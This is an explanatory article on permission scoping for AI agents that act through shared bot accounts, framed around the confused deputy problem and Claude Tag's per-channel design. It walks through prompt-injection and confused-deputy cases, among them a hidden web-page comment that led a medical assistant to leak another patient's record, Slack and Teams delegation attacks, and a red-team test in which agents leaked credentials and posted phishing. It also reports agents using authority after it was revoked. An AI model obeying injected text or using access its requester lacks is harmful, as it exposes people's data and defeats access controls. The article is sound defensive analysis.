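# Permission scoping for AI agents that act through a shared bot account

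## Bots, tokens and the confused deputy problem

In computer security, permission scoping means deciding which operations a program may perform, and on which objects. It matters for AI agents because one agent often works for a whole team or company. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which let it search a document store, post a message, edit a wiki page or propose a change to a codebase. An agent that serves many people often acts through a shared account of its own, which an administrator sets up as a bot, an app or a service account. Claude Tag, an Anthropic assistant that people summon by mentioning it in a Slack channel, is a current example. Problems arise when the shared account has wider permissions than the person making the request, because the service that the agent calls checks the account's permissions, not the person's.

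### From a message to an action

Suppose an employee writes "Add last week's signup figures to the launch page" in a channel. The employee is the requester, the person whose message or event started the agent's task. Software around the model passes it this message and a description of each available tool. The model cannot open the wiki or anything else itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request with a tool's name and arguments, other software runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The signup task might take three of these requests, known as tool calls: a database query, a search for the page, and an edit whose arguments are a page identifier and the new text. After each result, the model either emits another call or writes its answer.

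The code that runs the edit has to show the wiki which account is calling, so it attaches a credential, typically a token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), a widely used internet standard, defines an access token as a string that denotes a specific scope, lifetime and other access attributes. The scope is the set of operations and objects that the credential allows. According to Slack's *Scopes*, a Slack app starts with no access, and each scope adds one kind of action or data, such as reading the messages in a channel. Slack's *Tokens* indicates that access also depends on membership, so an ordinary bot token does not open a private channel that the bot has not joined. When the call arrives, the service validates the token and carries out the operation if the token covers it.

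Some designs keep the token away from the model. Anthropic's *How agent identity works* describes a sandbox that holds no credentials and a network proxy that checks each outgoing request's destination and then adds the matching token. The model can't leak a token it never receives, but it can still request anything the token gives access to.

In a conventional web application, a person logs in and clicks a button, and the application decides whether to allow the action based on that person's rights. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) identifies four parties that may all be distinct when an agent acts: the actor that chooses the action, the user who asked for it, the software that holds the credential, and the service that receives the request. The paper also separates authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization,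 which decides whether that caller may do a particular thing. People often conflate the two. A valid bot token authenticates the assistant but doesn't show whether the employee who typed the message could have edited the launch page.

### Acting as a person, acting as itself

An app does not have to act through its own account. *Bot and user tokens explained* (Ussery, 2026) describes the two main kinds of token that Slack issues. With a user token, Slack treats the app's actions as if a particular person had performed them, so messages appear under that person's name and the app can see the channels that person can see. With a bot token, messages appear under the app's name, and the permissions belong to the app. The same scope can exist for both kinds of token. For example, the permission to post messages lets an app post as itself or as the user, depending on which token has it.

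GitHub makes the same distinction. An app can act as an "installation", with the permissions it received when somebody installed it, or on behalf of a user who has authorized it. When it acts for a user, the app can access only what both it and the user are allowed to access, so an app that can read a repository still cannot read it for a user who lacks access. The audit log then lists the user as the actor and records that an app was involved. GitHub recommends acting on behalf of a user when the app should take only actions that a specific user could perform, and acting as an installation for automated workflows without user input.

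Agents are given shared accounts partly because these take less upkeep, even though acting as the user looks safer. On GitHub, every member of an organization has to authorize the app separately before it can act for them. Ussery warns that a Slack app that runs entirely on user tokens breaks when that user's account is deactivated, which is a problem if the app has to post a report every Monday.

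The other reason for using a shared account is that an agent in a channel may have no single user to act as. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) describes three engineers and a product manager debugging a problem with the agent, and asks whose permissions should apply when more than one person is directing it. Agents also react to events hours after the person who set them up has logged off. And an agent using one person's account could expose that person's private documents to colleagues in the channel. These are good reasons, and a shared account is often a deliberate choice, but it also has drawbacks.

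### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The confused deputy problem got its name long before language models. Norm Hardy's three-page paper *The Confused Deputy* describes it in the October 1988 issue of *Operating Systems Review*. The story took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on its computers to many customers at once. Hardy calls it "nearly true" because he changed inessential details.

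One of the programs was a compiler, which translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run. It was in a directory named SYSX, and customers started it by typing RUN (SYSX)FORT. They could also name a file for its debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they made the compiler record statistics in another file, (SYSX)STAT. The compiler needed permission to write in SYSX, which ordinary customers didn't have, so the team gave it a "home files license" that let it write to files in its own directory.

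The company's billing information was in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the name and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the license, and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and the company lost them. Hardy does not say whether the user meant any harm, but the mechanism is the same either way.

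The mistake is hard to find. The user was entitled to run the compiler and choose an output file, and never had permission to write to BILL. The compiler needed its license to write statistics to STAT. The operating system applied its rule as written. Hardy also considers checks that the compiler might have made and rejects each one. A ban on output files in other directories would stop a legitimate practice. Nobody could have written a ban on the directory SYSX, because that name did not exist when the code was written, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there anyway. A ban on the name BILL would protect only one sensitive file, and the compiler would need a new version whenever someone added another. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone granted the license, even though that change touched none of the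 code.

Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the license, and could not specify which one a given write relied on. This makes it a confused deputy, a program that has more authority than its caller and wrongly uses it on the caller's behalf. Tymshare's first fix was a system call that let a program explicitly select one authority. A request to open BILL under the user's authority would then fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and mechanisms other than file access also granted authority. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file had grown until they took fourteen "ands" and "ors" to write down. Hardy's own remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference to an object that gives whoever holds it permission to use that object.

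### A language model in the compiler's place

The case of an agent is closely parallel, with the shared account's token corresponding to the license and the argument of a tool call to the file name. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six national cyber security agencies from five countries, describes the pattern as a user with few privileges getting an agent with many to do what the user could not do directly. In one of its scenarios, an agent that installs software patches has been given write access to the whole file system for that purpose. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

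Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, put the condition in symbols. Let R be the set of pairs (who, what) for which access is permitted. A confused deputy attack occurs when an action reaches a target such that

(user, target) ∉ R, while (agent, target) ∈ R.

In one example, an employee who has no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent runs the query using the access it has for administrative work. But an action isn't necessarily wrong just because the agent has permissions the user lacks. Hardy's compiler used such permissions every time it wrote to the statistics file, which the user could not write to, and its license was meant for those writes. A gap between the two sets of permissions therefore creates the opportunity for a confused deputy, but whether a given use of the gap is wrong depends on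 whose purpose it serves.

The security company Quarkslab built a deliberately faulty medical assistant that demonstrates the confused deputy problem in a few lines of code. A patient logs in and chats with a model, which has a tool that takes a patient number and returns that patient's history. The tool doesn't check that the number belongs to the logged-in patient, so a patient can get another patient's record by giving the model that patient's number. Quarkslab then added a sentence to the system prompt limiting the model to the logged-in patient, and the same request failed. But the model returned patient 2's record after Quarkslab gave it a web page about a diabetes study, with a hidden comment saying that accurate analysis required that patient's full history. The model was Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024. A current model might well resist such a crude trick, but the tool would still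 return the history for any patient number it received.

The hidden comment is a prompt injection, meaning text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. The article treats the weakness as fundamental because a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks one part as instruction and another as data. Users often do want the agent to follow outside text. In an example from Siu and colleagues, an agent told to cook from a web page should follow the line about the oven temperature but not a line about emailing customer data.

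Hardy's compiler took the file name from its user and passed it on unchanged, whereas a model composes its tool-call arguments from everything in its context. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) defines this new kind of deputy by three properties: it has authority over more than the current request needs and selects what to use; it may select differently given the same input; and it receives instructions and data through one channel. Only someone who could run the compiler at Tymshare could misdirect it, but anyone who can file a support ticket can misdirect an agent that reads those tickets. Baig and colleagues add that a run of successful trials can bound how often the model chooses wrongly but can't rule out that it will. They conclude that no security argument should depend on the model choosing correctly.

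Prompt injection and the confused deputy remain separate problems all the same. The patient in Quarkslab's first trial injected nothing and simply asked.

### One assistant, three colleagues

As a running example, a small invented company has an assistant that acts through a shared account with read access to 100 documents. Ana can read 60 of them. Ben can read 30 of Ana's 60, and Chi can read 10 of Ben's 30. All three work in one channel, where each can give the assistant tasks and read all its replies. The assistant can also edit a wiki of 1,000 pages. It created 50 of those pages, 20 of them at Chi's request.

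Chi asks the assistant in the channel for a summary of the reorganization plan, which Ben can read but Chi cannot. The model emits a tool call, the software attaches the assistant's token, and the document store confirms that the assistant is allowed to read the plan. Should access have depended on the assistant's permissions, Chi's, or those of everyone who will see the answer?

Chi asks the assistant to correct "the launch page". To make the edit, the model has to pick one of 1,000 pages and pass it as an argument to a tool call. It may pick the wrong page, or one that a sentence in some document steers it towards. The software's designers have to decide how the assistant can choose a target and which pages it may change: all 1,000, the 50 it created, or the 20 it created for Chi.

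## How a shared account lets people exceed their own permissions

A shared account lets people do more than they could do themselves whenever the service behind a tool checks only the account's permissions. That is how Chi can get a summary of the reorganization plan. Some vendors tell customers this can happen. Notion warns in its help page *Custom Agents security features* that anyone who can use an agent their team has built in the Notion workspace app might get information through it that they couldn't get directly.

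### The size of the gap

The condition that Siu and colleagues give for a confused deputy attack, that the agent may access a target and the user may not, concerns one target at a time. All the targets that satisfy it make up the excess access, meaning what the shared account can do and the requester cannot. If P stands for the set of things that a person or account may do, then

excess access = P(agent) − P(requester),

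where the minus sign takes out of the first set everything that is also in the second.

The invented company's assistant can read 100 documents, and Ana can read 60 of those, so Ana's excess is 40. Ben's excess is 70 and Chi's is 90. The people with the least access stand to gain the most, and a contractor who joined the channel without access to any document would have an excess of 100. Documents that the assistant can't open don't affect the excess. If Ana also had 25 private notes that the assistant couldn't open, her excess would still be 40.

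A plain count of documents ignores what they contain and what can be done to them, though one salary file matters more than ninety cafeteria menus. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a formal model of how authority passes between programs, treats a privilege as a pair of an object and a right over that object. By that definition, someone who may read a wiki page but not delete it has excess access if the shared account lets them delete it. The model also adds causation to the definition of a confused deputy, so the user must send a request and the deputy must perform the operation because of it. If the assistant opens the reorganization plan at night to update a search index, it is not a confused deputy, because nobody without access asked it to open the plan. This stricter definition is still too broad, because it also covers the usage statistics that Hardy's compiler properly recorded.

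The shared account can also belong to a person. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, an agent can run on the credentials of the employee who made it, so P(agent) becomes that employee's permissions. If Ana had built the assistant this way, her excess would be zero, Ben's 30 and Chi's 50. Microsoft (2026) warns that this arrangement risks privilege escalation and bypassing separation of duties, the rule that no one person may carry out every step of a sensitive process. It suggests blocking the maker's credentials for production agents that many people share, so that users act with their own.

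### Asking, knowingly or not

Deliberately using the shared account's extra permissions takes no technical skill. Chi can know that the reorganization plan is confidential and ask for it anyway. The agent will often comply, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes this to the fact that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever sends a prompt. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests can't detect the problem from the wording, because a personnel manager could properly send the same message. Confirming the sender's identity doesn't solve the problem, which is that the sender lacks permission.

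Strangers exploited a gap of this kind in Instagram's account recovery in the spring of 2026. Instagram's owner, Meta, ran an AI-assisted support tool for people locked out of their accounts, who could ask it to send a password reset link to an email address. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, the system did not properly verify that this address matched the one on the account, so it sent reset links for some accounts to people who did not own them. These people had no right to reset the accounts, but the support system could start a reset for them.

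Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reported that instructions for the takeovers circulated on Telegram and that attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. SecurityWeek also named the retailer Sephora as a victim. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected and date the breach to April 17, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it on May 31. Meta calls its counts an upper bound because some people who reset a password and logged in may have been the accounts' real owners.

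Krebs on Security described people tricking a bot. Meta said the tool worked as intended and blamed a bug in "a separate code path". Meta's explanation is more informative because it identifies a check that should have rejected the request whatever the model passed along, though Meta also has an AI product to defend. Meta's actions fit that explanation, as it disabled the tool, cancelled the outstanding links and said it would repair the check before relaunching. Attackers who had reset a password still could not log in to accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

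Chi could also get confidential material by accident. Suppose Chi asks what the company has decided about hiring. The assistant searches all 100 documents and writes a summary from five of them, and Chi can't tell that one of the five was confidential. If the choice of documents had nothing to do with permissions, the chance that Chi was allowed to read all five would be about 3 in a million. Even for Ana, who can read most of the store, it would be only about 7%. In a real company people mostly ask about things they work on, so the odds would be better, though probably not good enough to rely on.

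Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested a version of the honest request. They built small simulated companies in which several agents share the work. In one of these, an agent passes a request to another agent with more access. An inventory lists the fields the requester may receive, and the records also contain restricted fields, so the researchers could check whether any of those got through. Across the simulated companies, agents repeatedly took actions that seemed reasonable given what each could see but broke organization-wide rules. The researchers designed these companies to contain such risks, so the results do not show how often real ones leak data. One fix they describe is to pass along the requester's permissions when one agent delegates to another.

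Ma and colleagues also score task completion separately from rule violations, because a workflow can finish its task and break a rule in the same run. This makes a violation hard to notice when the requester means no harm. The requester gets a good answer, no error appears, and a log that records only the shared account shows the assistant reading documents it is allowed to read. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) examines how agents can also go beyond their assigned work when nobody has asked them to and no attacker is involved.

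### Text from outside the company

An outsider who emails the company has no permissions in its systems, so P(outsider) is the empty set and the excess is everything the shared account can do, including reading all 100 documents and editing all 1,000 wiki pages. To use any of that access, the outsider has to get text in front of the model. Agents read a lot of text from strangers, and Baig and colleagues mention inbound email, support tickets and suppliers' PDFs.

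Surapani and colleagues trace one path from an inbox to an action:

1. A user tells an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox.
2. One message contains text that asks for something else, such as a payment.
3. The agent hands this request to a second agent that deals with finance, without passing on the restriction that the task was read-only.
4. The payment tool receives a valid credential and carries out the operation.

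The service that receives the call can determine which account made it, but it can't determine that a sentence in an email caused the call or that the user had authorized only a summary.

Nothing along this path limits the outsider to the permissions of the person who started the task. If the document store checked the requester as well as the account, text that reached the assistant during one of Chi's tasks could expose at most Chi's 10 documents. When the store checks only the account, the text could expose up to 100 documents no matter who started the task, and the outsider only has to wait until somebody asks the assistant to read the message. An attack may expose far fewer documents, or none. The model may ignore the text, and an outsider who wants to read documents also needs a way to get their contents out, such as a tool that sends email. Damaging a wiki page doesn't require getting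 anything out.

The formal condition misses some of these attacks. Suppose that during one of Ana's tasks, text in an email gets the assistant to forward a document to a stranger. If Ana is allowed to read the document, the condition doesn't hold. Siu and colleagues cover this separately as indirect prompt injection, which they define as a case where the agent follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective.

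Text that steers a choice within the task is a harder case. In one example from Siu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to order ingredients, and the recipe page names a particular payment card. They count the order as a violation, even though it serves the user's objective, because only the user should choose the card. Their combined formula doesn't quite match this verdict, since its clause on sources allows an outside instruction whenever the action serves the objective.

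The outsider can also be a piece of software, as a 2022 study showed before language models ran many workplace bots. *Experimental Security Analysis of the App Model in Business Collaboration Platforms*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, examined the third-party apps that companies add to Slack and Microsoft Teams. The researchers couldn't read the apps' code, which ran on the developers' own servers, so they went through each way apps and users interact, built malicious apps, and tested these against a few real apps in private test workspaces. They also collected the permissions or features that 2,460 Slack apps and 1,304 Teams apps declared in the official directories in 2021.

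In a delegation attack, a user installs a malicious app and allows it to send messages in the user's name. The app then messages another app's bot, which acts as though the user had asked. One target was the Teams bot of Bitbucket, a code-hosting service, which could merge proposed changes into a codebase on a user's instruction. The bot asked for confirmation first, but it accepted a typed reply, which the malicious app could also send. If the codebase was public, an attacker could propose a harmful change and have the bot merge it.

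The bot could not have noticed, because Teams did not distinguish messages a user wrote from messages an app sent on the user's behalf. Slack did record the difference for posted messages, so a receiving app could choose not to respond. If a platform attributes an app's message to Ana, an agent that checks the requester's permissions before acting will check Ana's and allow the request.

On Slack, 563 apps (23%) requested permissions that would let them launch a delegation attack, and 1,493 (61%) were potentially vulnerable to one, which the researchers describe as a worst-case estimate. On Teams, 427 apps (33%) accepted typed commands. Chen and colleagues list those 427 apps as capable of the attack in their conference slides. In the paper, they treat the apps as potential victims and explain that Teams apps did not declare whether they would ask to act for a user. The Slack and Teams percentages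 therefore measure different things and cannot be compared directly.

In another of the study's attacks, Slack was the confused deputy. An app without permission to read private channels could obtain messages from them because Slack filled in link previews using the user's access and did not check the app's. Of the 1,640 apps that had not requested that permission, only 11 had the other permissions the attack needed. In a summary on the site of USENIX, which ran the conference, the researchers write that Slack acknowledged this problem. Neither company considered the remaining attacks vulnerabilities, since both view a workspace as a trusted environment, a view that is harder to defend when an agent in the workspace reads email from strangers.

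### Access that outlives its revocation

A person's excess access can grow without any change to the agent. Suppose Ben moves to another team and loses access to 5 documents, so he can now open 25 instead of 30. The assistant can still open 100, so Ben's excess grows from 70 to 75. He can still reach those 5 documents through the assistant, even though an administrator removed his own access to them.

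The agent's own authority can also lapse during a task. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a software release based on one approval, which the owner then withdraws. The code hasn't changed since the approval, so a version check passes and the release goes out. This is an old kind of bug, in which a program checks a fact and acts on it later without checking again. When an agent works for an hour on one request, there is plenty of time for the fact to change.

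Santos-Grueiro ran five models through 18 tasks in which an approval or some other relevant fact could change during the task. The prompt stated the authorization rule. Without notice of the change, all five models usually completed their tasks with unauthorized effects, even when they could have used one of their own tools to discover it. Timely notice prevented nearly all such effects for the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer for Qwen and Gemma. The first three could evidently apply the rule once they knew of the change, but they seldom rechecked the facts before acting.

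In a separate set of coding tasks, agents had to fix a bug, test the fix and publish it to production, but they lost permission to publish before the last step. All twelve fixes had passed their tests. A service that checked only the state of the code accepted all of them, while one that checked the permission at the moment of writing accepted none.

Deployed products have had related faults. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 advisories (public notices of security flaws) about three agent products. The developers have since fixed the flaws. In five, an approval stayed valid after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of a script. In the other twelve, the approval had never covered what the agent did.

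Removing an app doesn't always end its access. Chen and colleagues found that a Slack app could schedule a message in a user's name and that Slack would still send it after somebody removed the app. The problem was worse on Teams, where uninstalling an app left its permission to act for a user intact because that permission belonged to the user's Microsoft account, not to Teams.

Administrators can look for such leftovers. Microsoft lists dormant agents and connections as a source of "stale privileged access" and recommends reviewing them in an inventory. Notion requires at least one of an agent's editors to have access to each resource connected to it, and automatically stops the agent if they all lose access. This prevents an agent from running after everyone responsible for it has left. But Ben can still ask the assistant for the 5 documents as long as one editor can open them.

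### Two Slack agents under attack

Most of these problems turned up together in a test of two agents that a workforce was using, an IT and security assistant named Saturday and a developer assistant named DevBot. *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede's poster at the hacker conference DEF CON 34 in 2026, reports on a month of red-teaming (authorized attempts to break a system) against them. The abstract describes kinds of failure but gives no success rates, so the results show that these failures happened in working systems but not how easily.

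Beede found that the agents used service accounts with excessive permissions when they should have applied the requesting user's permissions. This is the confused deputy problem that Hardy described, and *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of frameworks for building agents, is about the same failure. Beede also found that GitHub access continued after a user had disconnected it. A user in that position has no further option in the interface and no obvious way to discover that disconnecting didn't work.

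In threads with several participants, an agent could confuse one person's context with another's and leak other employees' Gmail and Zoom data. This can happen even without an overpowered service account. If Ana, Ben and Chi each connect a mailbox to one assistant, and the software lets the assistant use any of the three while it answers in a shared thread, then P(agent) includes all three mailboxes. Each colleague then has excess access to the other two mailboxes.

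The last two findings concern what attackers could make the agents do. Prompt injection caused agents to misuse tools and disclose part of a service account's credentials. A complete credential would be worse than any single bad tool call, since its holder could use the account without going through the agent. Beede also got an agent to post a fully formatted phishing message in a Slack channel that reached all staff. The excess access was the right to post to everyone, and the message appeared under the name of an assistant that employees were used to trusting.

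## Giving the agent its own permissions for each channel

A company can keep the shared account and still reduce excess access by giving the agent different permissions in each channel. An administrator decides what the agent can reach in the engineering channel separately from what it can reach in the sales channel. Claude Tag works this way. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), it became available in beta on Slack on June 23, 2026, for Team and Enterprise customers.

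### From the mention to the reply

Suppose the invented company's assistant ran on Claude Tag and Ben asked it in the channel to chart last week's signups. Anthropic describes the path of such a request:

1. Ben's message starts a session in the thread beneath it.
2. Claude works in a credential-free sandbox, an isolated computing environment that serves this thread alone, where it can run code and write files.
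3. To query the data warehouse, Claude sends a request out of the sandbox. The request reaches Agent Proxy, a network checkpoint that compares the destination with the administrator's rules.
4. If a rule assigns a credential to that destination, Agent Proxy takes the credential from a separate store and attaches it.
5. The warehouse receives the request from a service account that an administrator set up for Claude, checks that account's permissions and returns the data.
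6. Claude posts the chart in the thread under its own name.

Anthropic's security documentation lists two other possible outcomes at the proxy. If the administrator has allowed the destination but assigned it no credential, the request goes out without one. If no rule allows the destination, Agent Proxy blocks the request, so an injected instruction to send data to a stranger's server would fail there. These rules don't cover GitHub requests, which go through a separate proxy, or web searches, which run on Anthropic's servers.

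The proxy limits where data can go but has little effect on which records Claude can read. An administrator can restrict a credential to certain web addresses and methods, for example to allow reading but not deletion. Anthropic's *Give Claude access to your tools* explains that these limits control which parts of a service Claude can call, not which records the service returns. To keep Claude away from particular documents, the administrator has to restrict the service account itself, for instance by sharing only some Google Drive folders with it.

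None of the six steps checks whether Ben may see the signup figures, and the company would have trouble adding that check at the warehouse. For some connections, Claude identifies itself with a signed token instead of a stored credential. According to Anthropic's *Identity token reference*, the token identifies the organization, the agent, and usually the Slack channel, but not the person who made the request. A service that receives this token could therefore block a whole channel but not Ben alone.

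### Bundles, channels and direct messages

Administrators can grant access through bundles, which are named sets of connectors, code repositories, allowed websites, plugins and instructions. A connector gives Claude a credential for one tool. According to Anthropic's *Configure per-channel access*, a bundle can apply at one of three levels: all of Slack, one workspace, or one channel. A channel normally gets its own bundles plus everything from the levels above. If two bundles hold credentials for the same service, Claude uses the one from the narrowest level, and if the service refuses that credential, Claude does not try the other. A company can therefore attach a read-only warehouse key to the whole workspace and give the data team's private channel a key that can also write.

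Administrators have to set up per-channel permissions themselves. The first credential they add for a service from the main connectors page works in every workspace and channel as soon as they save it. A company that connects its document store this way, which is the quickest, ends up with the single broad account that per-channel permissions are supposed to replace. Removing a bundle from a channel leaves in place anything the channel inherits.

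In the design Anthropic published in June, each private channel has its own identity, while the public channels in a workspace share one. Claude can't reach code from the legal team's channel unless someone has granted that channel access, or read the legal team's documents from the engineering channel. Memory is separated too, so what Claude learns in a private channel stays out of the wider workspace.

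One-to-one direct messages work differently. Anthropic explained in July that a direct message has no channel to which an administrator could attach an identity, so the session runs on the person's own Claude account with the tools that person has connected. Ana could ask there about any of the 60 documents she can read, without using the assistant's service account. People who haven't connected a Claude account can also send Claude direct messages for a limited time. Anthropic notes that these sessions use Claude's own identity, with the same bundles as a channel the person might create, so a private conversation can give these people the same excess access as a public one.

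### Anthropic's case for a separate identity

Anthropic argues for giving agents their own permissions partly because an agent can't easily act as any one user when it works unattended or in a thread with many people. The company estimates that the length of task an agent can reliably finish alone has been doubling about every four months. An agent with a separate identity keeps the same permissions regardless of who is speaking or who has left.

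The stronger argument for giving the agent its own permissions is that several people may steer the same task. With four people steering, there is no obvious person whose permissions the system should check. Long unattended tasks don't by themselves rule out user checks, because a system could record who set up the task and check that person's permissions at each step.

A separate identity keeps people's private documents out of the channel and is also easier to revoke. An administrator can end its access in one place instead of going through dozens of employees' accounts. This matters because access can continue after a user disconnects it, as Beede found with GitHub. In Claude Tag, too, a running session may keep a deleted credential for a short time.

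Anthropic acknowledges that a channel member without direct access to a repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel's profile grants Claude that permission. It calls this unusual but necessary for agents that work on their own and for whole teams. The gap between the agent's permissions and the requester's is therefore deliberate, and the relevant question in Anthropic's model is what the agent can do in a given compartment.

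Whether this still counts as a confused deputy depends on what the administrator intended, though Claude Tag behaves the same way regardless. If the administrator attached a repository to a channel so that everyone there could consult it through Claude, a member who does so is using access they were meant to have. If the administrator was thinking only of the engineers and forgot that two contractors were also in the channel, the contractors get access that nobody decided to give them.

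### Joining a channel as a grant of access

*Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026), from the security company Tenable, observes that Slack's channel settings have become part of a company's access control, because nothing checks what the person who typed "@Claude" may open in the connected service. Slack's own GitHub integration instead uses each person's GitHub token, so it shows them only what they could already see.

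Anthropic gives a similar warning about public channels. In most workspaces anyone can join one, so the rule for joining also determines who can use the bundles attached to it. An administrator can also attach a bundle to every channel whose name fits a pattern, such as names that start with "inc-" for incidents. Anyone who can rename a channel can then give it that bundle by changing its name to fit the pattern.

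Tenable reports that, for services other than GitHub that use a sign-in, the bundle reuses the credential of the administrator who connected them. If that is a personal login, everyone in the channel can use Claude to read what the administrator can read. Anthropic tells customers to create a dedicated account for each service instead, and doing so avoids the problem.

Tenable sent its observations to Anthropic on June 30. Anthropic clarified the model the same day, and on July 2 it confirmed that it had passed the comments about setup and documentation to its product team. The design worked as intended, and Tenable, which describes itself as an Anthropic partner, says so. Tenable also sees an advantage in the design, because people who act through Claude in a channel cannot use their own privileges, so Claude writes only to places that an administrator chose.

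In August, the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on computer security, carried a harsher assessment. *7 Claude Tag Security Risks* (Borah, 2026) calls the central problem "authorization laundering" and gives the example of a product manager who has Claude roll back a software deployment that the manager could not roll back directly. Borah also argues that people join channels for visibility or convenience and that few companies have mapped who can invoke which agent. Borah works for Akto, which sells security products for agents, and the proposed remedy, a check at the moment the agent acts, is close to what such companies sell. Anthropic's documentation nonetheless confirms Borah's description of the problem.

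Anthropic answers this objection only with settings that customers can apply. Customers can put sensitive bundles in private channels, which people need an invitation to join. Tenable would also require approval for invitations and restrict who can send them. By default, anyone in a channel can invoke Claude, but on the Enterprise plan an administrator can require a role that includes Claude Tag.

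That last control can't be set for individual channels. Anthropic says Claude Tag has no per-channel list of permitted people, so a company can't let Ana and Ben use Claude in a channel while excluding Chi only there. All the built-in roles include Claude Tag, so the restriction affects only people with a custom role that leaves it out. A person who can't invoke Claude can still read its replies to everyone else.

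Borah's other main complaint is about logs. When Claude reads a table in the warehouse, the warehouse records Claude's service account, and an investigator who wants to know which employee asked has to match that entry with one in Anthropic's log. Anthropic answers that administrators can view a log of everything Claude has done and who requested each task. On GitHub, Claude's pull requests (proposed code changes) link back to the Slack thread that produced them. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork*, a vendor's guide, describes four separate audit trails with no single log of every action, and treats the connected service's own log as authoritative. So an investigator can usually identify the employee with some work, but the warehouse's administrators can't do so from their own records.

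The two companies' advice also differs on where to start. Borah recommends starting with read-only access and the fewest permissions needed. Anthropic writes that the teams that get the most from Claude grant it generous access from the beginning and cut back later, but in the same article it advises customers to begin with a baseline in a few channels, read the audit trail, and extend access one grant at a time. The second suggestion is safer and much closer to Borah's.

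### Scoping to the least-privileged member

Administrators can remove excess access altogether by limiting Claude's access in a channel to what the channel's least-privileged member has. Anthropic mentions this option in half a sentence.

In the invented company, Chi has the least access of the three, with 10 documents. To apply the rule, an administrator would create a service account that can open only those 10, put its credential in a separate bundle, and attach that bundle to the channel. Ben and Ana can also read all 10, so everyone's excess falls to zero. Chi's request for the reorganization plan now fails because the assistant can't open the plan either.

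In that channel, the assistant can no longer help Ana with 50 documents or Ben with 20, even though each is entitled to read those documents. They could open a private channel without Chi, where Ben would be the least-privileged member and the assistant could have access to 30 documents. Ana would have to use direct messages for the remaining 30. Each of these places is safe while its membership stays the same, but the company now has more channels to manage, and people have to remember which one to use for each question.

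Then somebody invites a newcomer who can read none of the documents. The assistant can still read all 10, so the newcomer's excess is 10. No administrator changed any permission, and the person who sent the invitation may not have known that the channel had a bundle. To restore the rule, the administrator would have to either keep the newcomer out or remove all 10 documents from the bundle, which would make the assistant useless for document questions there. An excess can also arise without an invitation, if Chi loses access to a document that the service account can still open.

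The phrase "least-privileged member" also hides an assumption. It works for Ana, Ben and Chi because Chi's documents are all among Ben's, and Ben's are all among Ana's. In most companies people's permissions overlap only in part. An accountant with 10 finance documents and a recruiter with 12 personnel files may have nothing in common, and scoping the agent to the accountant would give the recruiter an excess of 10. The condition that removes everyone's excess is

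P(agent) ⊆ P(member 1) ∩ P(member 2) ∩ … ∩ P(member n),

so the agent may have only what every member has. This common set can shrink when someone joins, but it can never grow. If each member could read a random half of the 100 documents, three members would share about 12 and seven members fewer than one. Colleagues' permissions overlap more than that, since they work on the same things, but a large general channel probably has little in common beyond what the whole company can read.

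### The audience problem

The checks described so far cover only the person who asks, but other people in a channel also read the answer. If Ana asks the assistant about a document in a channel that includes Chi, and Ana is allowed to read the document but Chi is not, the check on Ana would pass and Chi would still learn what the document says. This applies to 50 of Ana's 60 documents.

*When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) retells a scenario from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity. A chief financial officer adds an agent to a Slack channel, where it uses the officer's credentials. A junior analyst asks about the third-quarter compensation budget. The agent retrieves the budget and the executive salary schedules, because the officer has access to both, and posts its answer to the channel. The analyst and everyone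 else in the channel now know the chief executive's salary. Kolhe notes that an agent with a service account has the same problem, because permissions are checked when the agent retrieves the data but not when it posts.

Kolhe proposes computing, before the agent retrieves anything, which documents every member of the audience may see, and issuing a credential limited to that set. For Ana, Ben and Chi, this gives the same 10 documents as before, but software would work out the set for each request, so a newcomer with no access would reduce it to zero at once. Kolhe prefers this to scanning the answer for sensitive content afterwards. A scanner has to recognize a salary however the model phrases it, whereas a file the agent never opened can't leak into the answer. But Kolhe acknowledges that the calculation needs accurate permissions from every connected system. It would also still limit Ana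 to those 10 documents in the channel.

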